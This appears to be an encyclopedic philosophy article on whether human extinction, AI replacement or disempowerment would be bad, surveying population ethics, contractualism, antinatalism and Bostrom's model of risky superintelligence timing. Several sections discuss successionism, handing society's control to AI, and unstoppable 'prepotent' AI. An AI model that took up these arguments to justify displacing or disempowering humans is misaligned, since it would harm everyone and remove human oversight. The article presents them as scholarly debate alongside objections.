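# Arguments that human extinction or disempowerment would not be bad

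## What extinction, disempowerment and replacement mean

Existential ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with the end of humanity. Its central question is what exactly would be bad about that end. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that between 66% and 70% of their American and Chinese respondents thought extinction within the next hundred years would be a bad outcome. Fewer than one in ten thought it would be good, and the rest chose neither. Respondents most strongly endorsed three reasons: the loss of all human progress, a failed duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. These reasons are of different kinds, since the pain would fall on people alive at the time, while progress would be lost even if nobody suffered.

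The philosopher Émile Torres (2025) writes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that for most of Western history, almost nobody thought human extinction was possible. People believed nature was a Great Chain of Being, a complete, God-given series of creatures from which none could disappear, and Christians expected the world to end in eternal life for believers. The naturalist Georges Cuvier and others discredited the Chain in the early 1800s, and Christian belief among the educated declined soon after. Even so, Torres dates systematic work on the full range of views about human extinction only to about 2015.

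Much of the recent argument concerns AI. Some well-known figures in the field think it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity, a position known as successionism. Others favour a handover, in which humans deliberately give AI control of society and live on under it. These proposals have different downsides, and neither is the same as everyone dying.

### Three outcomes

Terminal extinction means that humanity dies out and leaves no successor. This could happen through an engineered pandemic that killed everyone or a worldwide decision to stop having children. In extinction with successors, no biological humans remain, but beings they made or became carry on. These might be AI systems, uploads (human minds copied onto computers), or a new species that people had engineered themselves into. In disempowerment, humans survive, perhaps in great numbers and comfort, but permanently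 lose control over their collective future.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) describe how people could lose control and still survive. They call AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if all of them wanted to. People might still be able to steer the transformation a little, and they might live through it. Critch and Krueger call the technology unsurvivable only if the new conditions make human survival impossible.

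They doubt that disempowerment and extinction are far apart. Human bodies need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and temperature and air pressure within narrow limits, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. Most ways the Earth could change would therefore kill people, and a technology that nobody can stop would probably push some condition past its limit unless its makers had taken great care. Disempowerment may in practice lead to extinction, but it is a separate outcome, and a person can object to it without expecting anyone to die.

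Critch and Krueger also distinguish a stranger possibility, in which AI leads humanity to extinction and people could change course at any point but never do. No one is overpowered in that case, or in a handover, where humans give up control deliberately. A handover counts as disempowerment only if humans can never take control back.

### What the word "humanity" refers to

Critch and Krueger leave open whether humanity would be extinct if only digital emulations of people remained. They suspect the answer makes little difference to present-day safety research, but it matters a great deal to the ethics of extinction, as the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns shows in *‘Humanity’*.

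In its plainest sense, the dictionary one, "humanity" means all human beings. This can refer to a set of persons, whose membership changes completely about once a century, or to the species, which lasts through those changes and ends when the last *Homo sapiens* dies. Valuing the species requires something that valuing the set of persons does not. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which can be kept going without planting a second forest, but only if its trees are replaced as they die. Likewise, someone can cherish every living person without wanting anyone else to be born, but wanting the species to last means wanting at least some births.

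Neither sense captures everything people seem to have in mind, which she illustrates with three imagined cases. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can never rebuild the population. In The Stupid Virus, an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason, ending complex language, art and science. In Hell on Earth, everyone's life is wretched, for example because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. *Homo sapiens* survives in each case, but many people who want to prevent extinction would find these outcomes about as dismaying as extinction itself, and would be inclined to say that humanity was over.

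If so, they are using "humanity" to mean something more like a way of life: reasoning, culture, discovery, and lives that go well. The philosopher Johann Frick, whom Finneron-Burns discusses, imagines successive generations that each start from scratch, without knowing that any earlier one existed. Frick says that the species survives in this case, but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

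If humanity is a way of life, as in this third sense, then something other than humans might carry it on, though not everyone will welcome that conclusion. Uploads or conscious AI systems could do science, make art and flourish, perhaps for longer than people do and without physical pain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts this conclusion and defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Another philosopher, Toby Ord, would extend the word to any new kind of moral agent that humans create. On definitions like these, humanity might still exist in a world of machines with no humans.

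Finneron-Burns instead defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity has ended in all three of her cases, and it would also end if machines replaced people, however capable the machines were. She grants that anyone who requires human bodies must explain why bodies matter, because this requirement can look like speciesism, which is giving a being's interests more or less weight solely because of its species. One explanation she offers, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is that it can matter to us that our own kind does the thinking and singing, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe.

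So two people who both want to save humanity may want opposite things. One hopes that *Homo sapiens* will survive, while the other would accept its extinction, or help cause it, if the right successors were in place. Torres concludes that "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains what it covers. The terms "terminal extinction" and "extinction with successors" avoid this problem because both refer only to the extinction of biological humans and leave open whether their successors should also be called human.

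### Going extinct and being extinct

"Extinction" has a second ambiguity, which Torres addresses by distinguishing going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the lasting state of there being no humans. Two people might agree that it would be bad if a pandemic wiped out humanity. One might object only to the process, because it would cause terrible suffering and cut short about 8 billion lives. The other might also object to the resulting state, because vast numbers of people who might have lived never would. The astronomer Carl Sagan once put that number at 500 trillion, assuming humanity would otherwise last another 10 million years.

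Torres sorts the answers that philosophers give into three families.

On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad. A war that killed everyone would be as bad as any catastrophe could be, because no other could have more victims. But if everyone freely chose not to have children and lived contentedly to the end, their extinction might not be bad at all.

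On the further-loss view, extinction is also bad because of what would be lost without humanity. Proponents disagree about whether that loss is happiness, art and knowledge, or the only beings in the known universe who can act for moral reasons. They agree that even a gentle, voluntary extinction would be a great misfortune.

Pro-extinctionists think a world without humanity would be better than one with it. Most of them think that dying in a catastrophe would be dreadful and that only the state afterwards would be an improvement. They include pessimists, who think life is not worth living, and environmentalists, who think the rest of nature would do better without us. Torres also counts technologists who want a "superior" species to take our place. A pessimist might be horrified by that idea, because it would fill the universe with new minds. A successionist who finds replacement merely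 acceptable, no better than humanity carrying on, is not a pro-extinctionist.

The dispute between the first two families took its modern form in a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) drew in *Reasons and Persons*. It has three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Everyone can agree that each is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to see the step from peace to the 99% war as the bigger of the two. If only the number of deaths matters, they are right, because with 8 billion people alive, that war would kill 7.92 billion and the larger one would kill only 80 million more. Parfit nevertheless believed the step from 99% to 100% to be "very much greater".

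His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole possible history of civilization were a day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. Survivors of the smaller war could eventually rebuild civilization and continue that history, but the larger war would leave nobody to do so. Parfit thought that two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who value only the sum of happiness, would mourn the lost future happiness. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, but care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, would mourn the lost future achievements, which would probably have included the greatest ones.

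Torres describes the disagreement as one about the shape of a curve showing how the badness of the war rises with the number of deaths. At the last death, the curve rises sharply if Parfit is right and levels off if the equivalence view is right. For a pro-extinctionist, it would turn down. The case depends on the assumption that the surviving 1% would recover. If they had as little chance of recovering as the couple in Last Man Standing, the final increase in badness would be much smaller.

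Parfit's guess about other people was a good one. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave members of the public a version of his comparison in which 80% of people die instead of 99%. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% of the British sample and 19% of the American sample thought the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying was the bigger one. Among other participants, who were told that humanity would go on to a very long future better than today in every way if it survived, the figures were 77% and 67%. Many people seem to count the lost future once someone describes it to them.

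### The total view and the person-affecting view

Whether the lost future counts depends largely on whether it is good in itself to create someone who will be happy. This is a question in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, whoever has it. In *Population axiology*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves expresses the value of an outcome as the number of people who ever live multiplied by their average well-being. Zero well-being is usually set at the level where a life becomes worth living, so lives above that level add value and lives below it subtract value. Greaves and Ord point out that the total view makes the continuation and expansion of humanity extremely important. It also supports replaceability, the claim that creating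 a being with equal or greater welfare can make up for the loss of another, because the total stays the same or rises. The best-known objection is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. A population of 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit of welfare each, has twice the total welfare of 10 billion people with excellent lives, at 100 units each, so on the total view the larger population is better.

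On the person-affecting view, what matters is the well-being of people who exist or will exist anyway, and creating happy people is not in itself an improvement. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, which Greaves quotes, is that we favour "making people happy, but [are] neutral about making happy people". Greaves states this more exactly as a Neutrality Principle, which says that adding a person to the world, without changing anyone else's well-being, makes things neither better nor worse. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, applies a strong version of the person-affecting view to extinction. Suppose people discover how to live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children, and everyone chooses the long life. Human history ends when the last of them dies. If an outcome cannot be worse unless it is worse for someone,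 this ending is no worse than a future full of people, because there is nobody for whom it is worse. Parfit thought this principle was deeply mistaken, but not obviously so.

People who hold the total view usually hold the further-loss view too, and those who hold the person-affecting view usually hold the equivalence view, but there are exceptions. Someone could hold the further-loss view because extinction would end art and science, without accepting the total view. And if future lives were going to be worse than nothing on balance, the total view would imply that extinction is better.

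### Four invented scenarios

Fixed numbers make it easier to see where these views differ. The four scenarios below and all their figures are invented and are not meant as forecasts.

In all four, 8 billion people are alive tonight, each with 40 years left.

- **Continue.** They live out their lives, and 100 billion more humans follow, each living 80 years.
- **Sudden Death.** Everyone dies tonight, too quickly to suffer.
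- **No Children.** Everyone now alive lives out their 40 years, and nobody is born.
- **Successors.** This is No Children with one addition: 1 trillion AI systems come into being, and each lives 80 years.

Each year of human life holds 3 units of good and 2 of suffering, for a net of 1 unit of good. The value of a year of AI life depends on whether the AI systems are sentient, meaning they can have experiences that feel good or bad. If they are, each year holds 1 unit of good and no suffering, and if they aren't, it holds neither, no matter how active or intelligent they are.

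The table counts all years lived from tonight onwards, in trillions. The 8 billion people alive now have 40 years each ahead of them, or 0.32 trillion years in total. In Continue, later generations add 100 billion people with 80 years each, or 8 trillion years. In Successors, 1 trillion AI systems have 80 years each, or 80 trillion years.

| Scenario | Human years | AI years | Good | Suffering | Net total |
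|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 8.32 | 0 | 24.96 | 16.64 | 8.32 |
| Sudden Death | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No Children | 0.32 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Successors, AI sentient | 0.32 | 80 | 80.96 | 0.64 | 80.32 |
| Successors, AI not sentient | 0.32 | 80 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The last column gives the ranking on the total view. Someone who cares only about suffering would use the column before it, and someone with a person-affecting view would start with the 8 billion people who exist in every row. Successors has a large total because it has ten times as many AI systems as Continue has future humans. A year of sentient AI life has the same net value as a human year, since it contains less good but no suffering. If the AI systems are not sentient, Successors has the same total as No Children.

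The numbers give no weight to art, knowledge, justice or whether people chose their ending. They also count the last years of No Children as ordinary ones, though people who knew they were the last might well find those years bleak. Nor do the numbers reflect who is in control. Sudden Death and No Children are terminal extinction and Successors is extinction with successors, but no row represents disempowerment. If machines permanently took charge tomorrow in Continue and human lives went exactly as well as before, the total would still be 8.32.

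## The view that nobody is harmed by never being born

Anyone who thinks No Children, where nobody is born after tonight, is worse than Continue should be able to say whom it is worse for. The people alive tonight have the same lives in both scenarios. The 100 billion people who would have been born later never exist, so none of them misses out on anything. Some philosophers conclude that humanity could end peacefully without anything bad happening.

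### Making people happy and making happy people

Narveson's neutrality about making happy people usually rests on two claims, which Thornley sets out in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* before arguing against the view. The first is that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for some person. The second is that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because never existing would then be worse for that person, and nothing can be worse for someone who never exists.

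Thornley's own example shows the appeal of this view. Suppose a donor has $4,500. Giving it to a malaria charity will save a child who goes on to live 70 more good years. Giving it to a group that works against nuclear war will raise the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would bring 100 quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, the second gift adds ten lives on average, or 700 years, ten times as much as the first. Many people would still save the child. On a person-affecting view they are right, because the child exists and has something to lose, while almost all of the 700 years would go to people who might never exist.

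The total view can also require far more than $4,500. With a future that large at stake, the present generation might have to make its own lives barely worth living in return for less than a one-in-a-million improvement in the odds. Person-affecting views mostly avoid such requirements.

Most defenders don't extend their neutrality to miserable lives. Thornley imagines that Nikita can prevent a huge number of people with awful lives from being created, at a small cost to people who already exist. She seems right to do it, but if extra people never counted, her act would be wrong. Many versions of the view are therefore asymmetric. They hold that there is a strong reason not to have a child who would suffer terribly, but that a child's future happiness is no reason to have it. This fits what many people believe about parenthood, but it needs a justification, since happiness seems to matter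 to a child as much as misery does.

### A wrong needs somebody who could complain

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon reaches a similar position through contractualism, his theory that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, note two limits that Scanlon places on the reasons for rejecting a principle. The reasons can't appeal to impersonal values, such as the amount of happiness in the universe, and they must be individuals' own objections to what the principle would do to them. On this theory, an act is therefore wrong only if there is somebody who could complain of it.

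Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applies this test to four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

1. Millions who might have lived would never be born.
2. Reasoning beings and their civilization would be gone.
3. People alive at the time would suffer or die.
4. The prospect or experience of it would traumatize people.

She accepts only the last two. The loss of civilization is impersonal unless it distresses somebody, in which case it counts as trauma. She argues that the missing births fail the test because wronging someone means ignoring their interests, and a principle that lets us not create a person can't burden that person, who would never exist if we followed it. She adds that existence is a precondition for having interests, not an interest itself, so never existing can't set anyone back.

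Finneron-Burns does think causing extinction would usually be wrong, but her reasons imply that the wrongness depends on how extinction comes about.

### How the four scenarios rank

The simplest person-affecting views, called narrow views, compare two outcomes by counting only the happiness of individuals who exist in both. That leaves the 8 billion people alive tonight, who get 0.32 trillion units in Continue, No Children and Successors, and nothing in Sudden Death. On these views, the first three scenarios are equally good and Sudden Death is worse, whether or not the AI systems are sentient.

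This removes one objection to a peaceful end, namely that all the happy people who might have lived would never exist. The objection to killing remains. Sudden Death is painless, but it takes 40 years from everyone, and each of them could complain. Secretly sterilizing people would also give them grounds for complaint, since it would override one of the strongest wishes many of them have. A successionist can use this view to argue that replacing humanity is permissible if everyone alive agrees to it, but the view gives no reason to do it, because it treats a peaceful end and survival as equally good.

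The tie is also easily broken. If knowing that they were the last made people's remaining years half as good, No Children would drop to 0.16 trillion and Continue would win. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we do would lose its value for us if nobody came after us, and a contractualist could count that loss under trauma.

Bad lives in the future would reverse the ranking. Suppose 1 in 100 of the later people in Continue had a life as bad as the others' lives are good, at −80 units. On an asymmetric view that counts their misery but not the other later people's happiness, Continue falls to 0.24 trillion units and No Children scores higher. Some versions of the view avoid this by letting good new lives make up for bad new lives, though never for harm to people who already exist.

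### Risking extinction for much longer lives

Something that could kill existing people might also benefit them. Da Silva (2015) points out in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* that, on a strict person-affecting view, extinction is bad only if existing people lose more by it than they gain. A large enough benefit could therefore make up for their dying early.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out a case of this kind. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might kill everyone but would cure disease and ageing if it went well. About 170,000 people already die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

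His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has 40 years left if it is never launched. If it is launched and doesn't kill everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying would stay near 0.07%, about that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

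Life after a successful launch might also be better. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after, the highest risk at which launching still pays is 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these values:

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
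| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The threshold is high mainly because of the assumed cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years and made life no better, the threshold would fall to one in three.

Since waiting might make the launch safer, Bostrom also asks how long to wait. He assumes that existing people keep dying at a rate of 1 in 40 a year while safety research shrinks the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r, existing people get the most expected years from a launch after

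t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or at once if the answer is zero or less. Take a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, so that r is about 0.105. The best delay is 9.4 years. By then about 21% of the people alive today would have died of ordinary causes, and the launch would still carry a risk of about 19%. Waiting longer would cost slightly more in ordinary deaths than it gained in safety. With a starting risk of 20% the best delay is about eight months, and with 5% there is none.

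Other assumptions change these dates, though often not by much. In the 50% case, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the wait to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait shortens to 6.7 years, and adding a moderate aversion to risking one's life raises it to 8.4 years. In a more detailed model, safety research goes fastest just after a finished system becomes available for testing. Bostrom therefore suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he leaves future generations for later work.

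Leaving later people out of the count greatly raises the highest acceptable risk, as the figures from the four scenarios show. In Continue, the scenario with no launch, existing people have 0.32 trillion years, and a successful launch would give them 11.2 trillion. At a risk of 97%, launching gives them an expected 0.34 trillion years, slightly more than Continue. If the 100 billion later people are also counted, and a successful launch leaves their lives as they were, Continue is worth 8.32 trillion years and success 19.2 trillion, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 57%. If the human future were a hundred times as large, that limit would be little more than 1%.

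The 97% figure is odd even if only existing people count. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would therefore rate the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Few people would find the certain deaths acceptable. A contractualist can explain why, because each person killed has a complaint that no benefit to the survivors offsets.

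That complaint is weaker when everyone runs the same risk, but people can still object that nobody asked them. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks such a step should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He also doubts that most people want what the model maximizes. Many people, including Haggstrom, care about future generations, and this preference counts even if future people don't, because existing people hold it. Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for those now alive. Bostrom also concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot.

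### The non-identity problem

The best-known problem for person-affecting views involves choices that determine who will exist. Suppose a woman who conceives this month will have a child with a serious illness and a life barely worth living. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm, with an excellent life. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, nobody seems to have a complaint, because the sick child's only alternative was never to exist, and the healthy child never exists.

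Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It applies well beyond parenthood, because almost any large policy affects who meets whom and therefore who is born. Suppose humans permanently handed control of society to AI, and two centuries later people led narrower and poorer lives than people otherwise would have. Those particular people would never have existed without the handover. As long as their lives were worth living, they would have no complaint on a narrow view.

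Some defenders accept this and say that the woman does nothing wrong by conceiving now. Others adopt wide views, which pair people in one outcome with different people in another and treat each pair as one person. The two possible children then count as one child who could have 1 unit or 100, so she should wait. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Christopher Meacham develops a view of this kind and argues that it also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. On wide views, No Children and Continue are still equally good, because No Children contains nobody to pair with the later people. In Successors, however, if AI systems count as counterparts of the humans they replace and have better lives, a wide view would favour the AI systems.

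Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues that neither kind of view works. His case against narrow views adds a third option:

1. Create Amy, at 1 unit.
2. Create Bobby, at 100 units.
3. Create both, at 10 units each.

If the only options are to create Amy with 1 unit of welfare or Bobby with 100, narrow views permit either. If it is also possible to create both, creating only Amy looks wrong, because she could have had 10 units and Bobby could have had a good life too. Creating both also looks wrong, because Bobby could have had 100 units if he had been created alone. That leaves creating only Bobby as the one permissible choice. But then adding an option that nobody should take has made it wrong to create only Amy, which was permissible before. Defenders of narrow views must accept this or say that creating only Amy or creating both is permissible after all.

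Thornley objects to wide views with a case in which a couple make two separate choices. They first decide whether to have Amy, whose life would contain 1 unit of welfare, and many years later whether to have Bobby, whose life would contain 100. Suppose they have Amy and then decline to have Bobby. A wide view forbids this outcome when the couple choose between the two children in a single step. If declining Bobby is wrong here too, they have a duty to have a second child because of something they did decades earlier. If it is permissible, the same outcome is right or wrong depending on whether they reached it by one decision or two, even though the number of decisions seems morally irrelevant.

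Defenders of narrow views have a fairly good answer. What Amy can complain about depends on what else her parents could have done for her. Only the third option would have been better for her, so it isn't so strange that adding it makes a difference. Defenders of wide views can say that a couple who know both decisions are coming really face one choice among four outcomes, and that a couple who don't know have been unlucky. This is less satisfying, since the couple who knew would still have a duty to have Bobby decades later.

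### Thornley's fission argument

Thornley's other argument is meant to show that the view's advantages over the total view are mostly illusory. It uses an imaginary operation that Parfit made famous. Surgeons divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact copy of her body. The two people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness flows into both. Suppose there are three options, with welfare as follows:

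| Option | Anna before the split | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Split | 80 | – | – |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

Anyone who holds a person-affecting view must decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, whose happiness doesn't count in the usual way. If both are, only Anna's own years matter, and many versions of the view require No Split. But splitting looks good for Anna. If only Lefty woke up in Split B, Anna would in effect have survived and had 100 units instead of 80, and it is hard to see how Righty also waking up could make that worse for her. Split C looks better still, because there is more welfare and it is shared more equally. Those versions would therefore forbid something that is better for Anna and good for everyone else, which goes against the idea that made the person-affecting view attractive.

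Calling just one of them extra is arbitrary, because they start out alike. Thornley also considers counting each at half weight. Split C then scores 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, still less than No Split's 80, so the problem remains.

The last possibility is that neither is extra and both count in full, but then the view has the same problems as the total view. If everyone could split into enough copies, each with a life barely worth living, their total wellbeing would exceed that of a world of people with wonderful lives, and the view would require them to split. It could also require making a new, happy copy of one person instead of relieving another person's suffering.

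A defender can say that these results are less troubling than the originals, because splitting benefits the people who split, whereas the Repugnant Conclusion involves sacrificing people for the sake of strangers. Thornley doesn't find this very comforting. A defender can also blame the practice of adding up welfare, but someone who holds the total view could give that up too. Thornley's argument weakens the case for choosing a person-affecting view to escape unpleasant conclusions. It has less force against someone who holds the view because they can't see whom No Children would be worse for, and who is willing to say that Lefty and Righty continue Anna's life in a way that no new baby does.

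### Whether possible people can have claims

Beard and Kaczmarek question the claim that nobody would be worse placed, arguing from within contractualism. They adopt Parfit's idea, from his last paper, that being alive can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. If so, deciding whether to create a happy person means choosing between an outcome that is good for that person and one that isn't. Finneron-Burns says that we wrong people by ignoring their interests, but she counts only burdens, and people also have an interest in benefits. The objection can come from the person who would exist in the other outcome and be glad of it, so it doesn't have to come from someone who doesn't exist.

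They also reply to her view that existence is only a precondition for having interests. A child whose life would be nothing but agony seems to have a claim against being created. That claim is based on the kind of life the child would have, and a child who would be happy could have the same sort of claim to being created.

Finneron-Burns objects on practical grounds that if everyone who might have existed can complain, then almost anything we do wrongs somebody, because even everyday activities affect who gets conceived. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that the claims needn't be equally strong, and that those of existing people could take priority. They accept that giving possible people no claims at all is a legitimate position, but only one of several that a contractualist could take.

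If we add up benefits, which Scanlon would not do, even very weak claims by possible people break the tie. Suppose a benefit to a possible person counts for a hundredth of the same benefit to an existing one. Continue then scores 0.40 trillion and No Children scores 0.32 trillion. But if the AI systems are sentient and also have claims, Successors scores 1.12 trillion. Counting possible people strengthens the case against terminal extinction, but it may strengthen the case for replacement more.

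### Why extinction still seems terrible

Thornley mentions an objection to person-affecting views. Suppose the present generation will have wonderful lives whatever happens, but nobody will come after them unless someone scratches a finger. On stricter versions, which forbid making existing people any worse off for the sake of new happy ones, scratching the finger would be wrong. On milder versions, it would be allowed but not required. A defender can look for another reason to ensure that future people exist, as Frick does in arguing that humanity has a value of its own, but the welfare of those people still wouldn't be a reason.

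*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) responds to a 2024 paper in which the philosopher Jeff McMahan tries to explain why extinction seems the worst thing that could happen. McMahan considers a thought experiment by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a pill makes everyone alive better off but leaves them infertile. In Roberts's version, existing people have 10 units of wellbeing each if they all take the pill. If many refuse, existing people have 8 each, and a great many future people have 10 each. McMahan reasons that if it would be bad for everyone to take the pill, this must be because of the people who would never exist. They must matter for their own sake, and a good life must be a benefit to them.

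Roberts, who defends a restricted form of neutrality, agrees with all of that but denies that it shows extinction to be bad. She holds that possible people can matter without all of their losses mattering. On her view, a person's loss counts against an outcome only if the person exists in that outcome. The loss to a child who exists and suffers therefore counts. A child who would have been happy but never exists has also lost something, but that loss doesn't make the world without the child any worse.

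This gives her a reply to McMahan's argument that if a child's misery is a reason not to create it, a child's happiness must be a reason to create it. The miserable child exists in the outcome where it suffers its loss, while the happy child's loss occurs only in the outcome where it never exists. This is a principled way to justify the asymmetry, but someone who already thinks the missing happy people make extinction bad will see little reason to accept it.

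McMahan also imagines settling a distant planet, where most people would have good lives and a few would have bad ones. If only the bad lives count, it seems we must leave the planet empty, which is hard to believe. Roberts replies that settling it is permissible because every possible settler has a very good chance of a good life. A parent may take a similar gamble for a child who would otherwise have a life worth nothing. But she accepts that the settled planet, with its few miserable people, is a worse outcome than the empty one. Any realistic human future will also contain some miserable people, so her ranking of outcomes seems to make extinction better, other things being equal, even though she thinks we may keep humanity going. This is uncomfortably close to David Benatar's conclusion that coming into existence is always a harm.

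McMahan recognizes that his own position also leads to a dilemma. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many people believe, but if the reason to create a happy person is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept. One possible reply is that the reason is too weak to oblige any particular couple to have a child, but 100 billion such reasons together weigh heavily against extinction. Roberts rejects this kind of adding up. She says that having twenty more happy children wouldn't make up for letting a two-year-old's welfare fall from 10 to zero.

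## The view that ending suffering outweighs what would be lost

On a person-affecting view, a peaceful end to humanity might be no worse than survival. Some philosophers think it would be better, because nobody would suffer any more. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm to the person, however well their life goes. Negative utilitarians hold that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, or is all that matters. Roger Crisp doesn't commit himself to either position, but suspects that the worst suffering in our future may be too bad for any good to outweigh.

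### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, defends antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. He concludes that it would be better if humanity died out because nobody new was born. His main argument compares a world in which some person, X, exists with a world in which X never does:

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Present: bad | Absent: good |
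| **Pleasure** | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

In *Every Conceivable Harm*, a reply to his critics, Benatar explains that the entries on the right are comparisons with those on the left. The absence of X's pain is better than its presence, even though nobody enjoys the absence. The absence of X's pleasure is no worse than its presence, because there is nobody to miss it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing, but existing has none over never existing, so coming into existence harms X. Benatar's argument applies whatever the amounts of pleasure and pain. One critic, David Boonin, imagines a Lucky Child who would have a million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain. The argument implies that it would be better for even this child never to exist.

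Benatar thinks we should accept the asymmetry because it explains four things that many people already believe:

- We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child for that child's own sake, but not strange to avoid having one for its sake.
- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had it. Nobody can regret, for a happy child's sake, that they didn't have it.
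- We are rightly sad about distant people who suffer, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

### Other explanations of the same beliefs

Much of the criticism tries to account for these beliefs without the asymmetry. Rivka Weinberg, like Finneron-Burns, says that only those who exist have interests, so creating a miserable child sets back its interests, while not creating a happy one sets back nobody's. Benatar replies that she considers only what happens when someone breaks the supposed duties to create happy children and to avoid creating miserable ones. When people follow those duties, the pattern reverses, because creating the happy child serves somebody's interests, while not creating the miserable one benefits nobody. Weinberg needs a reason to count only the cases where the duties are broken, and Benatar says his asymmetry would provide one.

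Boonin proposes instead that missing out on a good life is worse for the possible child, but that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody who actually exists at some time. This explains why nobody has a duty to conceive the Lucky Child. Benatar objects that it can't explain the other three beliefs, which aren't about duties. If never existing is worse for the Lucky Child, its parents have an excellent reason to have it for its own sake, and a reason to regret not having it.

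Critics can also reject the beliefs. David Spurrett points out that people do say they want a child for the child's sake, and Skott Brill suggests that perhaps we should regret that some happy people were never created. Brill argues that if pleasure is good in itself, its absence must be worse than its presence. Benatar answers that pleasure is good for those who have it, which doesn't make it good that more beings exist to have it. He invents "shmersons", who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears, and finds it bizarre to think the world is worse for lacking them. Someone who holds the total view will accept that the world is worse without shmersons, at least if they would be happy enough, so the example mainly persuades people who already doubt that missing happiness matters.

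A more damaging objection grants all four entries in Benatar's table. Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, compares three possibilities for a woman called Davina, whose life would have two parts:

| Possibility | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Davina never exists | – | – |
| Mild life | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed life | 5 | −1 |

Benatar says that a life with no suffering, such as the mild life, is neither a harm nor a benefit, and that we should be indifferent between it and never existing. The mixed life seems better for Davina than the mild one, since she gains four units in the first part and loses only two in the second. If never existing were better than the mixed life, it would also be better than the mild life, which Benatar denies.

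Mogensen traces the problem to an assumption that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. He argues that neutral things can sometimes cancel out bad ones. If so, asymmetric person-affecting views needn't favour extinction either, because happy future people could offset the miserable ones.

Benatar could reply by denying that the mixed life is the better one to create. He suggests elsewhere that it may be reasonable to balance harms against benefits within a life, but that avoiding harm takes priority when we decide whether to create one. This reply would commit him to preferring a flat, painless life for a child over one with much more joy and a little pain, which is hard to believe if the choice is for the child's sake.

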